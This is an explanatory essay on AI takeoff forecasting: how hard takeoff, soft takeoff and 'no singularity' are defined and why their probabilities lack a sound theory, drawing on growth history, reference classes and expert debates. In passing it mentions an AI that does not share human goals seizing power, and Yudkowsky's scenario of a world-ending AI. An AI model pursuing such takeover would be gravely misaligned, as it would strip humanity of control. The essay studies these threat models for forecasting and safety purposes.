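# Why there is no good theory yet of the probability of hard takeoff, soft takeoff or no singularity

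## What takeoff is, and what a theory of its probability would supply

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The idea depends on a feedback loop called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems that can do AI research each help to make the next one better. Researchers disagree about where this leads. Some expect a leap within days or months, some expect progress to speed up over years or decades, and others think the loop will stall before it transforms anything. Many people have put percentages on these outcomes, but there is no accepted theory for calculating them.

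### Good's argument

The argument for a leap goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

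By definition, a machine that beats people at every intellectual task also beats them at designing machines. But the definition doesn't justify Good's "unquestionably", because it doesn't determine how much better the second machine would be than the first, how long it would take to build, or whether the third would improve on the second by as much. Good thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human intellect, doubling the cost would be enough to produce an ultraintelligent one, but he gave no calculation for this.

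He also wrote that people would more probably than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, though he presented this and his other conclusions as primarily his own opinions. He expected the machine to use a very large artificial neural net, as today's AI systems do, but nobody had built an ultraintelligent machine by 2001. It is hard to judge odds of better than even from a single miss, because events with a 60% chance fail to happen four times in ten.

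### Once round the loop

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord restates Good's argument as a chain of AI systems in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Each system creates the next, which is better at AI research than the one before.

In rough outline, one link of that chain at an AI company starts with an idea, perhaps a change in how a model learns from its data. Somebody turns the idea into code, and the company trains small models with and without the change and compares them. Most ideas fail, so the researchers work out why, adjust and try again. The changes that survive go into a large training run, which can occupy many chips for weeks or months and produces a new model. The company then uses the new model in the next round of ideas, code and experiments.

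AI already contributes to several of these steps. Ord's examples include AI systems that found better algorithms for training neural networks, designed a faster way to multiply matrices (most of the computation in a training run), wrote code for new AI systems and ran experiments to improve existing ones. He uses "recursive self-improvement" for the whole range, from people still doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it.

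Some steps would speed up more easily than others. A company can run many copies of an AI that does research, and GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026) estimates that this could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the thousands who now work on the most advanced systems. The copies would help with ideas and code, but experiments and training runs also need compute, the computing power of chips, and a million researchers sharing the same chips may spend much of their time waiting to use them. Ord calls the time for one full circuit the generation time, and the speed of takeoff depends a good deal on how far it can shrink.

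### Three outcomes

The same loop could produce very different histories, depending on how long each round takes and how much it improves the system. Suppose the first round takes a year, and each later round takes half as long as the one before because a better system is doing the work. The rounds last twelve months, then six, then three, and however many there are, they all fit inside two years. If instead every round takes a year and improves the system by the same percentage, progress compounds like money in a savings account, and the total gain becomes large only after many years. If each round yields half the gain of the last, the total gain never exceeds twice the first, and the loop stalls.

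A hard takeoff is too fast for society to respond while it happens, and is usually said to take minutes to months. A soft takeoff takes years or decades, with large effects visible along the way. "No singularity" means that AI never speeds up AI research enough to take AI far beyond human ability, though AI could still become very useful and widespread. "Singularity" here has the futurists' looser sense of a pivotal moment in the history of technology, rather than the mathematical sense of a point at which a quantity goes to infinity.

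*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, sorts expert opinion along similar lines. Those who expect a rapid takeoff think that automated research could compress years of progress into months or weeks, possibly inside a laboratory before outsiders notice. Those who expect a gradual takeoff reply that AI will speed up research slightly, then modestly, before it does so dramatically, so people will see it coming. A third group expects persistent bottlenecks, because research gets harder as it goes on or because progress depends on hardware, data or theoretical insights that AI cannot easily speed up. This view is milder than "no singularity", since a bottleneck may only delay a takeoff by a decade or so.

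The question has become pressing because AI systems now do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton and others, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, warned that a year's worth of advances might happen in weeks, as Olson (2026) reported in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*. They also said that such an explosion is far from certain, because limits on compute, tasks that are hard to automate, diminishing returns or slow training runs could prevent it.

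### What a probability can be

A 20% chance of a hard takeoff could mean several different things. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) distinguishes three ways a forecaster can defend a probability to a sceptic: by counting past cases, by deriving it from a model, or by appealing to personal judgement. A forecast of a 30% chance of rain tomorrow can rest on any of the three.

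The first method is counting. The forecaster looks up a hundred past days with the same season and similar pressure and wind, and finds that rain followed on thirty. The set of similar days is the reference class, and the share of them that turned wet is the base rate. It is hard to decide which cases count as similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives the example of its author's chance of living to eighty, which is different for men, for non-smokers, and for philosophy professors with two vowels in their surname. He belongs to all three groups. The choice of group does limited harm when records are long and the cases are much alike. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that for car accidents it might change the estimate by about 20%, which insurers can tolerate.

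The second route is to calculate. Meteorologists measure the state of the atmosphere, put the measurements into equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture, and compute how the weather will change. Since the measurements are never perfect, they repeat the calculation with slightly different starting values. If rain falls in fifteen runs out of fifty, the model's estimate of the chance of rain is 30%.

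We learn whether to trust counts and calculations in the same way, by checking their forecasts against what happens. A weather service, for example, issues a forecast every day, and by the next evening everyone knows whether it rained. Its forecasts are well calibrated if rain fell on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance, about 80% of the days given an 80% chance, and so on. The test needs many forecasts, such as a thousand days' worth, because one wet day can't show whether 30% was right. A good forecaster must also give higher chances before wet days than before dry ones, since someone who quoted the yearly average every morning would be well calibrated too.

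The person who glances at the sky and says 30% is stating a degree of belief, and there is nothing improper about that. On the most permissive view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, degrees of belief only have to obey the rules of probability and change in the right way when evidence arrives. For takeoff, the first condition means that the probabilities of the three outcomes must add up to 100%. One person can assign 80% to hard takeoff, 15% to soft takeoff and 5% to no singularity, while another assigns 5%, 15% and 80%. Both follow the rules, so the rules can't be used to choose between them.

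In daily life, people get round this by relying on forecasters with a track record, as when they accept a meteorologist's 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this stops working when the new question is too unlike the old ones. For example, a forecaster with a good record on elections would not persuade anyone that aliens are about to land. They are criticizing forecasts of human extinction from AI, and they also object that no realistic record could distinguish a forecaster who overstates very small risks from one who doesn't. That objection has less force for takeoff, because its odds are seldom so small, but there is still a lack of similar past questions.

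A percentage alone also does not show how much evidence supports it. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, gives the example of someone who has seen only three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Judging by those faces, the chance of rolling a star is one in three, but depending on the other three it could be anywhere from one in six to four in six. A theory of how dice roll would not narrow that range, because the range comes from not knowing what is on the unseen faces. In Lohn's scheme, a 25% chance of catastrophe can similarly express strong evidence for and against, in a ratio of one to three, or almost no evidence in the same ratio.

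An event without precedent can still have a well-founded probability. Nobody has observed an asteroid strike large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but Narayanan and Kapoor explain that scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, can relate the energy of impacts to their frequency, and can extend that relation to large ones. In 1965, while discussing how a machine might retrieve stored information, Good made the general point that estimating the probability of events that have never occurred takes "some nontrivial theory even in simple cases".

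### Four requirements

There is not yet a theory that gives the probability of takeoff the way meteorology gives the probability of rain. Such a theory would need outcomes defined well enough to check, a known mechanism, measured parameters and a record of tested predictions. It would not have to say which outcome will happen, since a 30% forecast of rain can be excellent without settling whether it will rain tomorrow.

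A prediction of "hard takeoff" can be checked only if forecasters agree on when takeoff starts, when it ends and how to measure the time between, just as a prediction of rain needs a place, a period and a minimum depth of water. Some writers measure takeoff in calendar time and others by the growth of the economy. Without agreement, two people who made different predictions could both claim that the same events proved them right. The possible outcomes must also cover every case without overlapping for their probabilities to add up properly to 100%.

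A mechanism is a rule for getting from a system's present state to its later states. Forecasters don't need one if they have enough past cases, which is why a car insurer needs no theory of why drivers crash. Nobody has a set of past takeoffs to count, so forecasts of takeoff have to rely much more on a mechanism. Good's loop is only an outline of one, since he gave no rule for how much each round adds or how long it takes. Sarma and colleagues, writing mainly about when AI will match people, found few independent models in the field and no systematic effort to reproduce the influential ones.

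The parameters are the numbers that go into the rule. For the atmosphere, they come from weather stations, balloons and satellites, and correct equations with the wrong air pressure still produce a bad forecast. In AI forecasting, some of the inputs are barely known. Sarma and colleagues give the example of the human brain's computing capacity, which many models use as a benchmark and for which estimates differ by factors of ten, a hundred or more. The results are very sensitive to such inputs, so people who start with different guesses can use the same model and still keep their original opinions.

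A track record is the hardest part to get. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters of human-level AI have no resolved forecasts to learn from, and that success on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to long, vague ones. They compare the field to the early days of climate projection and to pandemic planning. In the asteroid case, scientists tested parts of the theory on small events before applying it to a large one. A theory of takeoff could build a record in a similar way, by predicting how much each new AI system will speed up research on its successor and then comparing the prediction with what happens. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel goes further and argues that the question requires experiments.

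## Defining the outcomes before putting odds on them

Two people can expect the same events and still give different odds of a hard takeoff, because they time the takeoff from different starting points to different end points or measure different things. Definitions can refer to calendar time, economic growth, the share of human work that AI can do, or milestones in AI research.

### Clock time and world output

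In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined takeoff as the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence and classified takeoffs by duration. According to AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, he counts a takeoff as fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. A two-week takeoff would fall between fast and moderate. The start and end of a takeoff are harder to define than these ranges. AI systems are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so there is no obvious moment when one becomes human-level. "Superintelligence" might mean a system that greatly outperforms any individual in almost every field, or one that outperforms all of humanity working together, and AI could meet the first standard long before the second.

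In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that needs only economic statistics. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year interval that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. If the intervals could overlap, almost any economy would pass, because output that doubles in one year has usually at least doubled over the four years ending with that year. An eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year doubling, and so on. World output now grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling it in four years takes growth of about 19% a year.

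Suppose that world output grows by 20% a year for five years, and AI then goes from human-level to vastly superhuman in eight months. Output doubles in ln 2 / ln 1.2 years, or about 3.8, so a four-year doubling is complete before the leap begins. This takeoff is slow by Christiano's test and moderate by Bostrom's ranges. Some readers would call it hard, since eight months is less time than most governments need to pass a law.

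Even a test similar to Christiano's can give a different answer. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), written for the funder Open Philanthropy, focuses on the ratio between one doubling time of world output and the next. Davidson calls a ratio of four or more fast and a ratio of two or less slow. If growth in the example jumped straight from today's 3% to 20%, the doubling time fell from about 23 years to 3.8, a ratio of about six, so the takeoff is fast.

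In an online discussion of Christiano's views, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance of hard takeoff at 70% and of soft takeoff at 30%, the reverse of the odds that participants attributed to Christiano. He then explained that he had been using the words intuitively, and that if takeoff was defined by the doubling of world output he was "more like 85%". Changing the definition, without changing what he expected AI to do, raised his odds of hard against soft takeoff from a little over two to one to nearly six to one.

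His reasons came from another participant, Rob Bensinger, who had listed what a slow takeoff requires under the output test. It must be possible to build AI that can double the economy but is not yet superintelligent. Developers must choose to build it, businesses must use it on a huge scale, and regulators must let them. Superintelligence must also not arrive during the four years that all this takes. If any of these conditions fails, the takeoff doesn't count as slow, even if AI improved gradually in the laboratory for years. Bensinger also pointed out that the test applies only if world output doubles within a single year, which may never happen.

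### Tasks and milestones

Davidson's preferred measure starts earlier than Bostrom's. It runs from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them. Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the human brain does, including a plumber's decision about what to try next. He weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from adapting their work to the AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. Automating a task also requires enough compute to run the copies of the AI needed to replace everyone who does it.

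Nobody can currently measure this percentage directly, and the choice of starting point is subjective. In Open Philanthropy's summary of the report, Davidson calls 20% "fairly arbitrary". He thought 5% was too low because a few isolated successes, such as automated driving, might account for it, and 50% was too high because AI might already be transforming the economy by then.

Davidson measures takeoff from when AI can do 20% of the economy's work to when it can do 100%, which is roughly where takeoff begins by Bostrom's definition. Davidson's median for that period was three years, and he guessed that superintelligence would follow less than a year later. The same forecast is therefore a three-year takeoff by his definition and a takeoff of under a year by Bostrom's. Davidson's median rose to five years when he counted only tasks in AI software and hardware research. He expected AI to automate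 those tasks before most others, so by the time it could do 20% of the economy's work, it could already do well over 20% of the research, and the research would be moving quickly.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaces percentages with milestones:

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Replace the entire coding staff of an AI project |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Replace its human researchers too, matching the best of them at choosing and interpreting experiments |
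| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI | Equal or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial Superintelligence | Lead the best humans by twice the margin by which they lead the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

These milestones are more specific than "human-level", but forecasters still have to choose which two to measure between. Eli Lifland, one of the model's creators, gave a 30% chance of going from Automated Coder to superintelligence in less than a year, and a 60% chance of doing so in less than three. METR (2026), which tests what AI systems can do, starts takeoff later, at the Superhuman AI Researcher. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) starts takeoff at the Automated Coder but ends it before superintelligence, at AI that dominates top experts.

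Suppose that the Automated Coder arrives in January 2030, the Superhuman AI Researcher in January 2031, expert-dominating AI in July 2031 and superintelligence in September 2031. The takeoff lasts 20 months by Lifland's measure, 18 months by the measure in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* and eight months by METR's. If a takeoff is hard when it lasts less than a year, this one is hard by METR's measure and soft by the other two.

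### Ability, economic effect and sudden jumps

Many of these differences reflect a distinction between what AI can do and what it has done to the world. Davidson calls the speed of the first "capabilities takeoff" and that of the second "impact takeoff", and explains that either could be faster. If AI became superhuman within months but regulation and caution held back its use, its effects might take decades to spread. If more advanced AI were much quicker to adopt, its effects could arrive more suddenly than its abilities did. In his extreme case, regulation keeps AI out of the economy almost entirely until a system that does not share human goals seizes power.

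Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued for a fast takeoff, expects something like that extreme case. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he thinks a world-ending AI might arrive before ordinary people can buy self-driving cars, because only the cars would need government approval. People watching world output would then have little warning.

Output can also lag behind AI's abilities because production needs physical inputs, such as timber for a house. In Davidson's growth model, unlimited cognitive labour raises GDP only about fourfold if technology and the stock of buildings and machines stay fixed. Price statistics make output a still weaker measure of AI progress. If AI makes half of all goods vastly cheaper and the other half only slightly cheaper, measured output is much the same whether the first half falls to a tenth or a ten-thousandth of its old price.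 Conversely, Sarma and colleagues note that modest improvements in AI could transform the economy if businesses adopted them quickly.

Speed and continuity are also separate, though many writers use "fast" and "discontinuous" interchangeably. CeSIA's textbook chapter *Takeoff* treats speed as how quickly AI improves, and continuity as whether it improves smoothly and predictably or in unexpected jumps. Any combination is possible. AI might double in ability in a month, then a week, then a day, just as forecasters had predicted, which would be fast but continuous. It might also take decades to become superhuman, with long quiet periods between unexpected breakthroughs.

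A smooth process can look like a jump to people who watch the wrong measure. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes an economy in which AI can do anything people do and its output triples every year. If AI starts at about 1% of human output, it matches human output after four years and reaches three times human output after five. If human output stays constant, total output rises by about 2%, 7%, 20% and 50% in the first four years and doubles in the fifth. With even slight growth in human output, total output doubles over the first four years, so the takeoff is slow by Christiano's test. Yet total growth looks ordinary in the first year, even though AI output grows at the same rate throughout.

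### What "no singularity" leaves open

Forecasters have defined "no singularity" less clearly than the other two outcomes. In the discussion that Kokotajlo took part in, his odds and Christiano's each added up to 100% without it. One participant guessed that Yudkowsky would say 5% soft takeoff, 80% hard takeoff and 15% "something else", and explained the last figure only by saying that the future is hard to predict. Christiano has also said that some people use "slow takeoff" to mean that there will never be a singularity, which merges two of the three outcomes.

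"No singularity" covers at least three different outcomes. AI might never reach human level, perhaps because present methods stop improving. It might reach human level and do all the research on its successors, but this self-improvement might not sustain itself. This happens in some of the AI Futures Project's simulations, where AI reaches superintelligence only after its developers add more compute. Or governments might stop the work while it was still making progress.

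Two forecasters could both give "no singularity" a 30% chance, one because she thinks a treaty might prevent one and the other because he thinks the technology might stall. If a company announced an AI that could do all of the company's research without human help, he would have to lower his figure sharply, but she might raise hers because the announcement could frighten governments into signing a treaty.

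Published forecasts often exclude some of these histories by assumption. Davidson's simulation results are conditional on AI being able to do every cognitive task by 2100, so they omit futures in which it can't by then. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* quotes an AI Futures Project estimate that takeoff lasts 1.5 years "at full speed", which means with a laboratory's usual allocation of compute and no regulation. Such numbers need converting before anyone can compare them with unconditional odds. For example, if there is a 75% chance of full automation by 2100, and a 20% chance that takeoff lasts under a year given that automation, the chance of both is 15%.

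The word "singularity" also causes confusion because, in its mathematical sense, it means growth that reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord argues that AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree without growing this way. Evidence against such growth is therefore not evidence that AI will stay near the human level.

### A division that covers every case

To make the outcomes exclusive and exhaustive, a forecaster needs two thresholds, a deadline and a line between hard and soft. The clock can start when AI is able to do all AI research without human help, and stop when AI meets the AI Futures Project's definition of superintelligence. AI research is itself a cognitive task, so a system that reaches the second threshold will have passed the first. With a deadline at the end of 2100 and the line at twelve months, every possible history falls into one row:

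| Outcome | Position at the end of 2100 |
|---|---|
| Hard takeoff | AI went from the first threshold to the second in twelve months or less |
| Soft takeoff | AI went from the first threshold to the second in more than twelve months |
| No singularity: halted | AI has not reached the second threshold, and a ban on the work is in force |
| No singularity: fizzled | AI has reached only the first threshold, with no ban in force |
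| No singularity: never human-level at research | AI has reached neither threshold, with no ban in force |

The example in which AI goes from "human-level" to "vastly superhuman" in eight months, after five years of 20% economic growth, is a hard takeoff here, provided that those terms match the two thresholds. The earlier growth doesn't affect the classification because the table describes only what AI can do, so how much economic warning there would be is a separate question.

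These definitions are still vague in places. Nobody has a scale for checking whether one margin of ability is twice another, and "virtually all" tasks could leave out a few that matter. The twelve-month line puts takeoffs of eleven and thirteen months in different rows, although society would hardly notice the difference. Any takeoff still under way at the deadline counts as "fizzled", so an earlier deadline would move some soft takeoffs into that row. Partial restrictions are the most awkward case, because a takeoff that would have lasted eight months would count as soft if regulators stretched it to three years. Even with these definitions, the odds depend partly on what governments do.

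## Looking for base rates in history

No takeoff has happened, but some past events resemble one in some respect, such as economies that abruptly began to grow faster and technologies that jumped far ahead of their trend. A forecaster can treat these events as a reference class and use the base rate of dramatic outcomes as a prior, a starting probability to adjust for how AI differs.

People who predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping tend to be too optimistic, and imagining the details makes their predictions worse. They do better by recalling when they finished last year. Yudkowsky (2013) uses this example in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* to explain the difference between what psychologists call the outside view, a forecast from similar past cases, and the inside view, a forecast from the details of the case at hand. He accepts that the outside view works better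 for problems like Christmas shopping, but he does not accept that takeoff is such a problem.

The share of past cases in which something happened can mislead when there are few cases. If it happened in all three known cases, the share is 100%, but nobody should be certain about the fourth. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession corrects for this. After k successes in n cases, it puts the probability that the next case will be a success at (k+1)/(n+2), as though there had been one extra success and one extra failure. Three successes out of three then give 4/5, or 80%. The rule assumes that the forecaster considers every underlying success rate between 0% and 100% equally likely before seeing any cases, and regards the cases as interchangeable, like draws from one urn.

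### Three growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) built a reference class from the history of the world economy. He used 54 estimates of world output spanning two million years. For most of that time, economists estimate population and convert it to output by assuming that people lived close to subsistence. Hanson found that three periods of steady exponential growth, with transitions between them, fit the estimates well. He put the growth of the largest animal brains before these periods because, although it isn't economic output, it seemed to him the process that mattered until people appeared.

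| Growth mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
| Hunting and foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140 times |

If the next switch brings a speed-up of similar size, the economy will double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks (6.3 years divided by each of these ratios). In Hanson's illustration, the new growth first becomes noticeable in 2041, and within six years the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

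The three figures agree so closely partly because of the curve that Hanson chose for the switches. A simpler sum of exponentials fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. But it splits industry into two modes and puts the next doubling time anywhere from under three weeks to four years. When Hanson used only the data up to 1900, the simple sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold, while his preferred version predicted 22-fold. His preferred version also implies that growth is still speeding up towards a doubling every 6.3 years, but world output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019.

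The date of the next switch is even vaguer. If each mode lasts for a similar amount of growth, the preferred version puts the switch in 1976 or 1996, which have both passed, or in 2072 if the brain era is used for comparison.

Christiano's test can be checked against the same history. It counts a takeoff as fast if output doubles in one year without first doubling over four years. He meant this threshold to be more abrupt than anything in the historical record, but AI Impacts had found two precedents in one set of estimates. In both, from around the agricultural revolution, output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. Christiano accepted the correction, though he suspects that better data would make those jumps look less abrupt.

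### Growth that feeds on its own size

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer argued that a larger population should grow faster, because each additional person is another chance for a new idea, and new ideas raise the number of people the land can feed. Population estimates going back a million years roughly fit this pattern. Kremer also had evidence from something close to a natural experiment, since rising seas cut parts of the world off from one another at the end of the last ice age. On his theory, the regions with the most land, and so the most people, should have advanced fastest. By 1500 the connected lands of Eurasia and Africa were ahead of the Americas, which were ahead of Australia, which was ahead of Tasmania.

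Growth of this kind leads to a singularity in the mathematical sense. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted such a curve to world population and predicted, apparently as a joke, that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

David Roodman, writing for Open Philanthropy, applied the idea to world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and added random shocks to allow for events like the Black Death. In his fitted model, the median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 2031 to 2063, and the chance that output never explodes is one in 10^69.

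The model's near-certainty can't be used as the odds of a takeoff, because it is conditional on the model being right. Infinite output is impossible, so the equation must fail at some point, and nothing in it shows where. Roodman also tested the model by fitting it only to data before a given date and simulating what came next. Actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 exceeded at least 90% of the simulations, and since 1990 growth has been slower than the model predicts. The industrial revolution therefore looks more like one of Hanson's switches than a fluctuation around a smooth curve.

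A central worry in Ben Garfinkel's essay *Does economic history point toward a singularity* is that the early figures may be too weak to support either account. Standard estimates show faster growth between the years 1 and 1500 than in the ten thousand years before, but Christiano replied that an error of a factor of 1.5 in the population for the year 1 could change this comparison, and that the real error could be larger. Roodman agreed that the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may add little to verbal argument. He also observed that a history of separate bursts needn't be more reassuring than one of smooth acceleration, since Hanson's next growth mode could lead to another within days.

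A forecaster must also decide which stretch of the record to extend. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* leaves open whether to follow the long acceleration or the more recent stagnation. Extending the acceleration suggests an explosion in growth around the middle of this century, while extending the stagnation suggests none.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Nobel-winning economist William Nordhaus used modern statistics rather than ancient data. He worked out what they should show if computers were about to set off explosive growth, such as faster productivity growth and a rising share of income going to the owners of capital. Most of his tests came out negative, and he concluded that a singularity was not near. This is evidence about timing rather than a base rate, and it is out of date because his data come from before AI systems did much research.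 Such tests would also miss a takeoff that had begun inside a laboratory but had not yet reached the economy.

### Sudden jumps in technology

AI Impacts looked for technologies that had jumped ahead of their previous trends. For each measure, such as the height a projectile could reach or the time needed to cross the Atlantic, its researchers extended the earlier trend and calculated how many years of progress at the old rate a single jump equaled. Across 38 trends, they found ten jumps that clearly equaled more than a century of progress.

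Some of these jumps mattered less than their size suggests. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris in the First World War, sent shells 40 kilometres up, six times the previous record, but had little military effect. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic cut crossing times sharply only because aeroplanes were already much faster than ships but had lacked the range to make the crossing. AI could produce a similar jump if it became very fast at most parts of research while still unable to do a few essential ones, and then learned to do them.

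The researchers chose trends that they thought might contain jumps, so ten in 38 probably overstates how common jumps are. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to survey technologies without that bias and arrived at 24%. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued for a much lower starting estimate for AI, perhaps 5%. His reasons were that AI is an old field whose easy discoveries may be gone, that he saw nothing in it like the new physics behind nuclear weapons, and that a jump near human level is less likely than a jump at some point in AI's progress. Each adjustment is reasonable, but together they cut the estimate almost fivefold, and none is based on the count of past jumps.

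A jump equal to a century of progress on one measure might also leave AI well short of superintelligence, so a jump is not necessarily a takeoff.

### The evolution of human intelligence

For people who expect a hard takeoff, the most suggestive precedent is the emergence of humans. Yudkowsky argued this in 2008 in an exchange of blog posts with Hanson, later republished as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Humans share about 95% of their DNA with chimpanzees and have brains only about four times as large, yet they can do vastly more. If modest changes to a brain had such large effects, a few last improvements might also transform an AI once it crosses some threshold.

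Yudkowsky thought that the evidence suggested this only "lightly", because the two lineages separated millions of years ago, long enough for many small adaptations to add up. Christiano objects that evolution selected for offspring, not technology, so it could pass over large gains in intelligence until they happened to help with breeding. AI companies look for such gains on purpose, so they should find the halfway versions first.

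It is also hard to estimate the speed of a takeoff from this precedent. Hominid brains grew about fivefold over five million years, which is fast for evolution but very slow by any definition of takeoff. And only a species that became intelligent can count how often intelligence has evolved, so it will always find at least one success.

### Laplace's rule on three classes

Three of these classes have counts that can be used in Laplace's rule. All three of Hanson's finished modes (brain growth, hunting and farming) gave way to a faster one. AI Impacts found ten large jumps in 38 trends, but these counts fit the rule only loosely because one trend can jump twice. For human intelligence, Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* counts eight species of great ape and about 450 species of primate, of which one came to dominate the rest.

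| Reference class | k | n | (k+1)/(n+2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth modes that gave way to a faster one | 3 | 3 | 80% |
| Technological trends with a century-sized jump | 10 | 38 | 27.5% |
| Great ape species that came to dominate | 1 | 8 | 20% |
| Primate species that came to dominate | 1 | 450 | 0.4% |

The highest figure is about 180 times the lowest. The last two rows describe the same event but differ by a factor of 45 because one includes monkeys and lemurs. Laplace's formula causes little of the spread. A common alternative, which Freitas-Groff uses, adds half a success and half a failure instead of one of each, and gives 88%, 27%, 17% and 0.3%.

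The 80% is the least trustworthy number in the table. A mode in Hanson's series ends when a faster one replaces it, so the class cannot contain a failure. Counting centuries instead of modes allows failures. There have been two switches, to farming and to industry, in the about 20,000 centuries since two million BC, so the rule gives 3/20,002, or 0.015% per century. If the count begins when farming took over, there has been one switch in about 69 centuries, and the rule gives 2/71, or 2.8%.

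None of these figures is yet a probability of hard takeoff. One is the chance that the world economy will some day grow faster, another is the chance that a measure of technology will jump, and the others are chances that a species will dominate its relatives. To use any of them to estimate the chance that AI will go from doing all AI research to superintelligence within twelve months, a forecaster needs some account of how the two chances are related, which counting past cases doesn't provide.

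### The reference class problem

John Venn described the underlying difficulty in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but benefits nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both statistics are correct and both apply to an Englishman with tuberculosis, but the first is a reason for him to stay away and the second is a reason to go. Surveying more people from either group would make the figures more precise without resolving the conflict.

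The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. In Venn's example, that would be Englishmen with tuberculosis who had gone to Madeira, if there were enough of them. The narrowest class for takeoff is the set of occasions on which AI systems took over the research that produces AI systems, and there have been none. With k and n both at zero, Laplace's rule gives 1/2 for any question, so hard takeoff, soft takeoff and no singularity would each get 50%. A forecaster therefore has to use a wider class. Each widening adds cases that are less similar to takeoff, and the data don't determine where to stop.

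Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that treating probabilities as degrees of belief does not avoid the problem of choosing a reference class. Anyone with a 20% degree of belief in hard takeoff has still decided, perhaps without noticing, which facts about AI to take into account and which past events to treat as similar. On Hájek's view, the probabilities we can defend are conditional ones, such as the chance of a speed-up given that the development of AI is another growth transition, but people disagree about whether it is one.

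Yudkowsky complains that everyone who takes the outside view of takeoff seems to use a different reference class. The futurist Ray Kurzweil chose the steady improvement of computer chips, and Hanson chose farming and industry. One participant in an online discussion put the singularity among beliefs in the coming of a new world, which by his count have a success rate of 0%. People call this kind of dispute "reference class tennis".

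### Hanson and Yudkowsky on what past growth can show

In 2008 Hanson estimated a less than 1% chance that a single AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he took Yudkowsky's estimate to be more than 10%. They agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about which ideas a forecaster should trust when predicting something so unfamiliar.

Hanson wanted to use ideas that had already worked on similar cases. Anyone can devise a mechanism that leads to explosive growth, just as any new company can draw a sales forecast that stays flat and then shoots upwards. Investors discount such forecasts because very few companies achieve them. Economists have spent decades checking their theories of growth against data, and those theories already contain feedback loops. For instance, larger populations produce more inventors, and cheaper transport allows larger factories.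 Most loops soon weaken because people make the easiest improvements first, and Hanson counted no more than three in human history that had changed the growth rate of the world economy.

Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could help a team build better tools, which would then help it build still better ones. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But it never took over anything, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. His explanation was that powerful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, as well as a few big ones from a small team.

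Yudkowsky thought the comparison missed that an AI doing AI research is improving the researcher, whereas Engelbart's tools never improved the brains of the people designing them. He supported this with the Lucas critique, an argument from economics. Economists had observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, so it seemed that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting higher inflation. When the US Federal Reserve tried this, employers and workers came to expect rising prices, and the old relationship shifted. Robert Lucas concluded in 1976 that forecasters who expect the behaviour behind a pattern to change should model that behaviour instead of extending the pattern.

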